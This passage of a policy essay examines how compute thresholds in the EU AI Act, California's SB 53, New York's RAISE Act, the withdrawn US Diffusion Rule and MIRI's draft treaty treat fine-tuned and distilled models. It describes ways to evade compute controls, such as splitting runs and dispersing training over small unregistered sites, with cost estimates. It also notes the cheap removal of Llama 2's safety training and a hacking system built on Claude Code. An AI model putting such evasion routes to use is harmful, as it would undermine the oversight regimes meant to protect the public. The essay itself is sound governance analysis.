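Before the guidelines came out, Caputo warned that regulators would have to stretch the Act's wording quite far to cover reasoning training. The guidelines do this by counting reinforcement learning in the same way as pretraining. They also count all the compute used to train a base model, but only the compute a teacher model used to generate its answers.

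Under a separate rule, someone who modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' practical test for this is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

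The duties normally cover only the modification, such as documenting the new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, a modifier who passes the one-third mark must also meet the systemic-risk duties.

Cursor's Composer 2 would easily pass the test, because Cursor apparently added about three times the compute of Kimi K2.5. The total of about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP would also put Composer 2 above the systemic-risk threshold if Cursor offers it in the EU. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, at well under 1%, would fall far short of passing the test.

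According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the bar is deliberately high so that most developers can build on existing models without new duties. But a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model a great deal. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's blog post, reports that institutions have materially changed open models' capabilities with far less than a third of the original compute. A more worrying example is the removal of Llama 2's safety training for $200. The one-third figure is only an indication, so the Commission could still treat such a change as significant if it learned of it.

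The two thresholds also leave a gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, above the systemic-risk threshold, but the second company has added 31% of the first company's compute. On the practical test, neither company would have systemic-risk duties.

### The 10^26 thresholds in California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The text doesn't mention distillation or synthetic data.

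The law applies its duties to a "frontier developer", defined as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train a frontier model. A company that cheaply fine-tuned someone else's frontier model would have a frontier model but probably wouldn't be a frontier developer, though the wording leaves some doubt because the definition refers to a count that includes the original run.

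Frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover the security of unreleased weights. Frontier developers do not need permission to train or release a model.

The legislature knew this would leave some models out. It wrote that models "developed by smaller companies or that are behind the frontier" might pose catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions.

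New York's RAISE Act at first went further. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 also covered models made from a frontier model by "knowledge distillation". According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the distillation had to produce a smaller model with similar capabilities and use more than $5 million of compute. A model could therefore have counted as a frontier model because of its teacher, even if its own training used much less compute than the teacher's.

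Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that an amendment removed the clause, along with a condition that an ordinary frontier model must have cost more than $100 million in compute. The amended law defines frontier models much as California does and uses the same $500 million revenue test. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

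The clause would have done little about cheap distillation anyway. Its threshold was $5 million, which buys about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP at the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier for DeepSeek's student models, and those models cost thousands of dollars each. The original law also applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models, so the clause would mostly have covered large companies distilling their own models. The clause covered only supervised learning, so it would not have applied to a laboratory that used Claude to grade its model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

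New York's governor considered who would report harm from a modified model. Her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), lets a developer explain the limits of what it knows when it reports an incident with a model that an unrelated party has modified. The original developer may have little to report if the other party runs the model privately.

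The penalties are small for companies of this size. The amendment cut New York's maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's limit is $1 million per violation, less than 1% of the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run at the assumed prices.

Federal action could also override both state laws. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that Hochul signed the law soon after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so overriding these laws would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

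### The withdrawn American rule on exporting weights

The Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations to any country. The National Law Review explains that officials would normally have approved exports to a list of favoured countries and refused the rest. The department's export-control bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce the requirements due to take effect on 15 May 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

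The rule exempted published weights and most models built on them. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that a closed model derived from an open one stayed exempt unless its maker had added more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the compute behind the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. The rule also exempted any model trained with less compute than the most advanced open one. If someone had published the weights of a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with less would no longer have needed a licence.

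The controls described in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) would have covered closed weights produced in other countries on chips subject to American export law, including versions later fine-tuned or compressed. Approved data centres outside the favoured countries could have fine-tuned a controlled model if this took "no more than 25 percent of the training operations of the original AI model". For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, that allowance is 7.5 × 10^25, about twice what Meta used to pretrain Llama 3.1-405B.

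The conditions for those data centres didn't prohibit selling access to models through an API, so the rule would have kept a teacher model's weights from a foreign laboratory while letting the laboratory buy the model's outputs. The rule also let developers publish their weights, which would have ended its control over them.

### One derived model under four rules

Suppose a company takes an open base model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a little less than Kimi K2.5. It fine-tunes the model with another 10^24 FLOP, using answers from a closed teacher model that was trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. All the companies do business in the EU, California and New York, and the teacher's developer has more than $500 million in revenue.

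The company has added 20% of the base model's compute, and the total is 6 × 10^24 FLOP. For the European total, it also has to include the compute used to write the teacher's answers. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on it. If the teacher uses 500 billion parameters per token and writes 400 billion tokens:

2 × 500 billion × 400 billion = 4 × 10^23 FLOP

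That brings the total to 6.4 × 10^24, still well below the 10^25 threshold. The derived model would reach the threshold only if the teacher generated about 4 trillion tokens. The share for the one-third test stays at 20%, because for a model without systemic risk the guidelines count only compute that directly updates the weights.

| Rule | Base model's developer | Teacher's developer | Maker of the derived model | Does the teacher count towards the derived model? |
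|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Copyright policy and training-data summary | All duties, including those for systemic risk | None as a model developer | Only the compute for writing the answers |
| California's SB 53 | None | Reports and a risk plan | None | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first signed | None | Safety plan and incident reports | None, because the distillation cost too little | Yes, above $5 million |
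| RAISE Act, as amended | None | Reports and a risk plan | None | No |
| AI Diffusion Rule | None | Licence to export the weights | None | No |

The first entry assumes that the base model has a licence the EU accepts as open source. Otherwise its developer must also supply technical documentation. The distillation would cost about $1.4 million at the assumed prices, so even New York's original clause wouldn't have applied, unless a court had counted the price of the teacher's answers as a compute cost.

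The maker of the derived model has no duties under any of these rules, even though it used a teacher trained with three times California's threshold. It could have duties under the EU's rules if the Commission found that the fine-tuning had significantly changed the model, or that the model matched the most advanced ones. It would also take on a developer's duties if it added the same 10^24 FLOP to a weaker base trained with 2 × 10^24, even though the resulting model would probably be worse, because the addition would be 50% of the base's compute.

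### What a total in FLOP leaves out

In an essay written with Google DeepMind staff, Epoch AI lists three amounts of compute behind a distilled model: training the student, training the teacher and generating the teacher's outputs. European law now counts the student's training and usually the generation of the teacher's outputs. It excludes the teacher's training, even when one company owns both models. Large companies have good reason to distill their own models, since smaller ones are cheaper to run. Meta, for example, trained the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

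Counting all of the teacher's training would instead cover too many models. The model in the example would reach 3.06 × 10^26 FLOP, above every threshold, but so would any model trained on a thousand of the same teacher's answers. A hobbyist repeating the *s1* experiment would count as a frontier developer. Any model trained on recent web text could also exceed the thresholds, because some of that text came from other models.

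A regulator could instead count only a share of the teacher's training. Suppose the teacher generates 1,000 trillion tokens over its lifetime, and the student trains on 400 billion of them. The student's share would be 0.04% of the teacher's training, or 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is too little to matter. A proportional count would therefore cover almost nobody new, though it would avoid covering far too many people, as a full count would. Under either method, the student's maker would have to disclose which teacher it used, and a laboratory that had collected the teacher's answers through fraudulent accounts wouldn't want to do that.

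Generating synthetic data can take a lot of compute, even without formal distillation. Epoch AI reports that using GPT-4o to generate data for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining the model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, didn't count such compute. The EU counts it unless the data is publicly accessible. The Commission made this exception because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public text, but a developer could use it to lower its official total by publishing its synthetic data.

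A reward model can matter as much as the training it guides. OpenAI researchers credited a strong "universal verifier" and reward models for a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Building a good reward model can mean generating and scoring millions of answers, but the EU doesn't count the compute used to train it toward the final model's total. Two developers could therefore report the same total even if one used a much better reward model for reinforcement learning.

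Even a complete count would treat every operation as equally useful. With relatively little extra training, o1-high scored 95% on the hardest problems in a set of competition maths, compared with 50% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI thinks spending the same compute on more pretraining would have made almost no difference. Tools such as web search and coding software raise a model's ability further without any training. The essay concludes that periodically lowering the thresholds won't be enough, because nobody understands well how each kind of compute contributes to capability.

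### Compute as a first filter

These objections are weaker if regulators use the total only to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Epoch AI defends compute as a measure for this purpose. Developers allocate most of it before training starts, auditors can check it afterwards, and the figures are comparable between companies. Tests of dangerous abilities are more informative, but regulators can't run them until the model exists.

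The EU's law works partly this way. A developer that expects to pass 10^25 FLOP has to notify the Commission within two weeks, even if training hasn't finished. The developer can then argue that its model is less capable than the leading ones. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Caputo expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because the EU's AI Office lacks the resources to examine every model.

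When a compute threshold catches a harmless model, the error is easy to correct because the developer has every reason to tell the Commission. It is harder to correct when the threshold misses a dangerous distilled model, because the developer has no such reason and regulators would have to find the model themselves. This is easier with open models, since anyone can test them.

Epoch AI suggests that governments could also regulate organisations or particular applications of AI. If a law applied to a whole company, it wouldn't matter whether the company's model got its abilities from pretraining or from a teacher model. California and New York partly do this with revenue tests, but they apply them only to companies that have already passed the compute threshold. Revenue is also a poor guide to danger when a small laboratory can build on K3.

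Rules on how AI is used cover derived models regardless of how they were made. The AI Act already has separate rules for AI used in areas such as critical infrastructure and access to education. These rules work for organizations that want to obey the law, such as hospitals and banks, but not for criminals.

### What the laws can do about a foreign developer

The three laws govern what a developer has to assess, disclose and secure, but they don't limit the size of the original training run. A fine-tuned or distilled model comes under them only if its total compute is very large or, in the EU, if its maker adds a lot of compute.

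The EU's rules cover foreign companies most broadly. They apply to anyone who places a model on the European market, including by uploading it to a public repository for download there. If the rough estimate of 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP for Kimi K3 is right, Moonshot has systemic-risk duties in Europe, and publishing the weights doesn't exempt it. That much compute is below California's and New York's thresholds, and the Diffusion Rule would have exempted the model because its weights are published.

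The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026, but it might struggle to collect from a company with no assets in Europe. It could more easily keep K3 out of European products than remove the copies people have already downloaded.

A foreign developer can also avoid the duties by clearly barring others from distributing or using its model in Europe. If a company then builds the model into a product and sells the product in the EU, the European Commission treats that company as the model's provider, so the duties fall on a business that wants European customers and has a reason to comply. But the company may know little about how the model was trained, and it can't make the original developer test anything.

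Distillers abroad are harder to reach with rules about compute, because most of the compute they benefit from went into training somebody else's model. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues for targeting fraudulent access instead. American law against computer intrusion generally doesn't cover a customer who breaks a service's terms, but it might cover one who uses false accounts to get back in after the company has cut off access, however little compute that customer used. American prosecutors could bring such a case against a laboratory in Beijing, but they would have little chance of getting its staff into court.

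## A proposed treaty to halt large training runs, and what existing models could still become

None of these laws limits the size of a training run, but a draft treaty from MIRI's technical governance team would. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. MIRI fears that developers will build advanced AI before anyone knows how to give it goals compatible with human survival (*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, 2025). *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium, but the MIRI draft is much more detailed.

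Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet. Their draft is still useful for testing the ceiling and delay claims, because it raises the question of how far developers could get with existing models if large training runs stopped everywhere. The two claims are hard to tell apart while frontier models keep improving.

### What the draft would prohibit

The draft has separate limits for training a new model and for further training of an existing one:

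| Compute used in the run (FLOP) | Pretraining a new model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | Approval and monitoring | Approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring | Prohibited |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The limit for new models is about a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate of DeepSeek-R1's training compute. The limit in the last column is stricter because, by mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues don't think governments can stop people using those models, but think they can prevent large modifications.

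The limits would affect the derived models described above very differently. Cursor added about 170 times the permitted training compute to Kimi K2.5, so Composer 2 would have been illegal. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning was close to the limit, at roughly 0.7 to 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP depending on how efficiently the chips ran. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student took at most 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so it wouldn't have needed approval. Training a model the size of K2.5 for one pass over 400 billion tokens of Claude's answers would take 7.7 × 10^22 FLOP and would be legal if the inspectors agreed.

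The draft applies its limits to each run and leaves open whether a series of smaller runs on the same model counts as one. A developer could therefore try to keep each run below 10^22 FLOP and never ask for approval.

For runs that need approval, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and consent in writing. They would see the code and the data, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The coalition's technical body could make exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

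### Controls on chips and research

Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100 chips into a facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Owners could keep running existing models in these facilities. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. They could use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that nobody was training a prohibited model. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors couldn't verify.

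Scher and colleagues chose the figure of 16 partly because of how long a prohibited run would take on an unregistered cluster. At half their theoretical speed, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. At that rate, they would reach 10^23, the limit on further training of existing models, in about ten weeks. Training the largest open models takes more memory than 16 chips have, but a mid-sized one could fit. The limit on further training is therefore much easier to break in secret than the limit on new models.

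The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The restrictions cover research on better AI chips and on ways to train a model outside monitored facilities. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and think a few hundred of them are critical to frontier development.

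Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a cap on training would fail without such restrictions. They use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so governments would have to keep lowering the permitted cluster size until the rules covered home computers. They doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

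Progress can also come in jumps. The treaty's proposers cite an estimate that the Transformer cut compute requirements 7.2-fold, about two years' progress at the usual rate, and worry that a better way to use fine-tuning or inference could arrive with little warning. A different approach to AI might not need many chips.

The halt would also have to come early. Once a model that is dangerous to run exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new models, and Scher and colleagues expect that to require more invasive monitoring. In August 2025, they judged that existing models weren't obviously capable enough to speed up the development of superintelligence much. That judgement predates the 2026 models discussed above, so it may no longer hold.

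### How much better an old model can get

Researchers measure improvements to an existing model by their "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which training compute would have had to increase to produce the same improvement. Davidson and colleagues introduced the measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a review of published techniques such as giving a model tools or having it choose among several answers. Many of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than twentyfold. They usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

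To see how the calculation works, suppose that a model's test score rises by b points each time training compute increases tenfold, and that a new technique adds d points. Then:

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(d / b)

If b is 15 and the technique adds 12 points, the gain is about 6. If b is only 8, the same 12 points give a gain of about 32. A large gain can therefore mean that the technique is very good or that extra pretraining does little to raise scores on that test. Gains from different techniques also can't simply be multiplied, because two techniques may correct the same mistakes.

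Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applies the measure to the change from GPT-4o to o1. On three tests of science and maths, early reasoning models had a gain of roughly 10. A developer can get that gain only once. Leading models now come with reasoning training, and OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss suggests that another round may add little. The techniques in the 2023 review also add less now, since many developers build tool use and step-by-step reasoning into their models. The old figures show that improvements that take little compute can be large, but not how many remain for a model published today.

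### Gains from outside the model

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, bring the argument up to date. They call improvements that don't come from a better base model "non-model gains", and describe three sources of them:

- **Inference gain** comes from using more compute to answer, for instance by letting the model reason for longer or make many attempts.
- **Systems gain** comes from what developers build around the model, such as tools, elaborate prompts and teams of cooperating copies. It also includes fine-tuning for a narrow purpose.
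- **Asset gain** comes from combining the model with something its developer didn't have, such as classified data or specialised military hardware.

They expect further gains from putting models into robots, from models that keep learning while in use, and from interactions among many deployed models.

Some of their evidence for inference gain comes from small or open models. Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, matched OpenAI's o3-mini by repeatedly combining its own answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. For systems gain, they cite Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown software flaw. They also cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex hacking system around Claude Code in 2025. They have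 less evidence for asset gain because the assets are secret, but they cite Davidson and colleagues on specialised datasets worth a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute.

Goemans and colleagues conclude that testing and restricting models before release is still necessary but will achieve less as these gains grow. They want governments to consider rules for companies, AI agents, cloud providers and the systems built on models, and to prepare society for misuse that isn't prevented. Most of the authors work at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in spreading regulation beyond model developers. The paper reports no experiments of its own, and a few benchmark results don't show that a small model can replace a large one in general.

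They acknowledge the objection that the base model still limits what any system built on it can do, and that many of the most impressive systems used frontier models. They reply that even if the upper limit stays the same, more people will be able to do dangerous things as accessible models improve. This reply addresses how widely a capability spreads and leaves open whether weaker models can pass the frontier.

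Inference compute also has diminishing returns, as pretraining does, because each further improvement multiplies the cost again. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses a simple model in which doubling the training compute and halving the inference compute leaves performance unchanged. On that assumption, matching a model trained with 100 times as much compute takes 100 times as much inference compute for every answer. A question that cost 10 cents would then cost $10, which is a lot for a chatbot but little for an attacker looking for one valuable software flaw.

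The MIRI draft barely covers most of these gains. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes prompting and other methods that don't change the weights. The commentary includes inference algorithms in the research the treaty would restrict, and the technical body would watch for new prompting methods that greatly improve an old model. But lowering a training threshold in response wouldn't help if the old model's weights were already public.

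### What continues after the last large run

Capabilities would continue to spread under a halt, because anyone with a copy of Kimi K3 could keep using it and passing it on. Abilities that only closed models have would spread more slowly, because Moonshot and Z.ai couldn't train large new models to catch up. They could still distill a closed model into an existing open one, within the limit on further training, and a thief could still steal the closed model itself. The owners of closed models would also have less reason to release their old ones, since nobody could train better ones.

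Existing models would also keep improving. A halt on large pretraining runs would not directly slow this, and might speed it up, because developers would move their staff and chips to whatever was still legal. The 10^23 limit would prevent another model like Composer 2, but would still allow small reinforcement-learning runs, fine-tuning on a teacher model's answers, and better tools. The restrictions on research would slow the discovery of new techniques, though people could still combine published ones.

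Retraining would also come to need less compute, so a run below 10^24 FLOP could eventually match a model that once took far more. The cap on its own might slow this a little, since *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* attributes most past efficiency gains to innovations that help large models more than small ones. To slow it further, the draft relies mainly on its research restrictions. After corresponding with Scher and colleagues, Robi Rahman of MIRI assumed in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that training efficiency would still improve by 50% a year under the treaty. At that rate, a hundredfold saving would take about 11 years, compared with about four if efficiency tripled each year. The 50% is only an assumption, but the comparison shows how much of the delay would depend on controlling research.

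So a halt would be most effective at holding back the frontier, less effective at slowing the spread of capabilities that only closed models have, and least effective at limiting improvements to models whose weights are already public.

### Training spread over many small sites

A developer might also try to break the treaty by dividing a prohibited run among many sites, each too small to need registration. Chips in a data centre normally exchange results constantly over very fast connections. Newer methods let each site train alone for a while and then share a compressed summary of what it has learned, so an ordinary internet connection may be enough.

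Rahman simulated such runs for a well-funded developer and found evasion feasible. He estimates that the hardware would cost less than $2 million for a run of 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26. Evasion is therefore cheapest near the treaty's limit. Efficiency also falls as the number of sites grows, and the largest of these runs would produce a model only about as good as one from an ordinary run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

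The estimates for the bigger runs are also much less certain. The largest published run with these methods used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, so a 10^24 run would be about twice as large and a 10^26 run about 200 times as large. Further training is easier than pretraining to spread over many sites, which is another reason to doubt that governments could enforce the limit on existing models.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* recommends several countermeasures. A chip registry is especially useful because a dispersed run wastes compute and so needs more chips. Whistleblower programmes, inspections and financial investigations become more effective the longer a run lasts and the more people it involves. Limits on the memory of unregistered clusters also raise the cost of a dispersed run, and the MIRI draft now includes one. Rahman expects little from monitoring internet traffic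 or restricting connection speeds. He thinks governments could again detect such runs if the better measures were in place. The draft would also ban research on new distributed training methods, but the ones he simulated are already public.

### Objections to the treaty

The most obvious objection is that governments won't agree to the treaty. Scher and colleagues reply that leaders would act if they understood the danger, and suggest starting with smaller steps, such as hotlines and shared information about data centres. They argue that a partial halt wouldn't last. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the United States and China alone would gain perhaps a couple of years.

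A worldwide halt would need enforcement against countries that refuse to join or that cheat. The draft starts with sanctions and allows sabotage and military strikes as a last resort. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as precedents for most of its provisions, but they acknowledge that a precedent doesn't prove a measure will work. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. Chips are harder to find than missiles. Intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres with 10,000 chips. The draft requires countries to find clusters of 17, but Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

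The limits on research raise a different problem, because they would restrict what scientists may study, publish and teach. Scher and colleagues answer that the United States already restricts nuclear research, and that their proposed limits would not cover specialised applications. But American courts have never settled whether the nuclear restrictions violate free speech. It may also be hard to separate general from specialised research when a technique developed for drug discovery works as well on a general model.

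The treaty's proposers accept that inspectors' powers over chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government. They consider the alternative worse because whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence, perhaps fewer than ten people, might gain unrivalled power. They suggest international oversight and narrow legal powers as safeguards.

The treaty would also delay any benefits of more capable AI, perhaps for decades, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. People could keep using today's models, and the draft encourages safe specialised ones. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the remaining losses. Their argument is persuasive for someone who believes the risk is about that high, but someone who thinks it is a thousand times smaller, or that better AI would reduce other dangers, could reasonably reject the treaty.

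Other critics might find the draft too lenient because it lets countries keep their chips, so a government that broke the agreement could start a large run quickly. Destroying the chips would give other countries much more time to respond, possibly a decade or more, but it would also end most use of existing models. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips and rely on inspection. They admit that this approach works only while better AI still takes a lot of training compute, and that reasoning models were an early sign that this may be changing.
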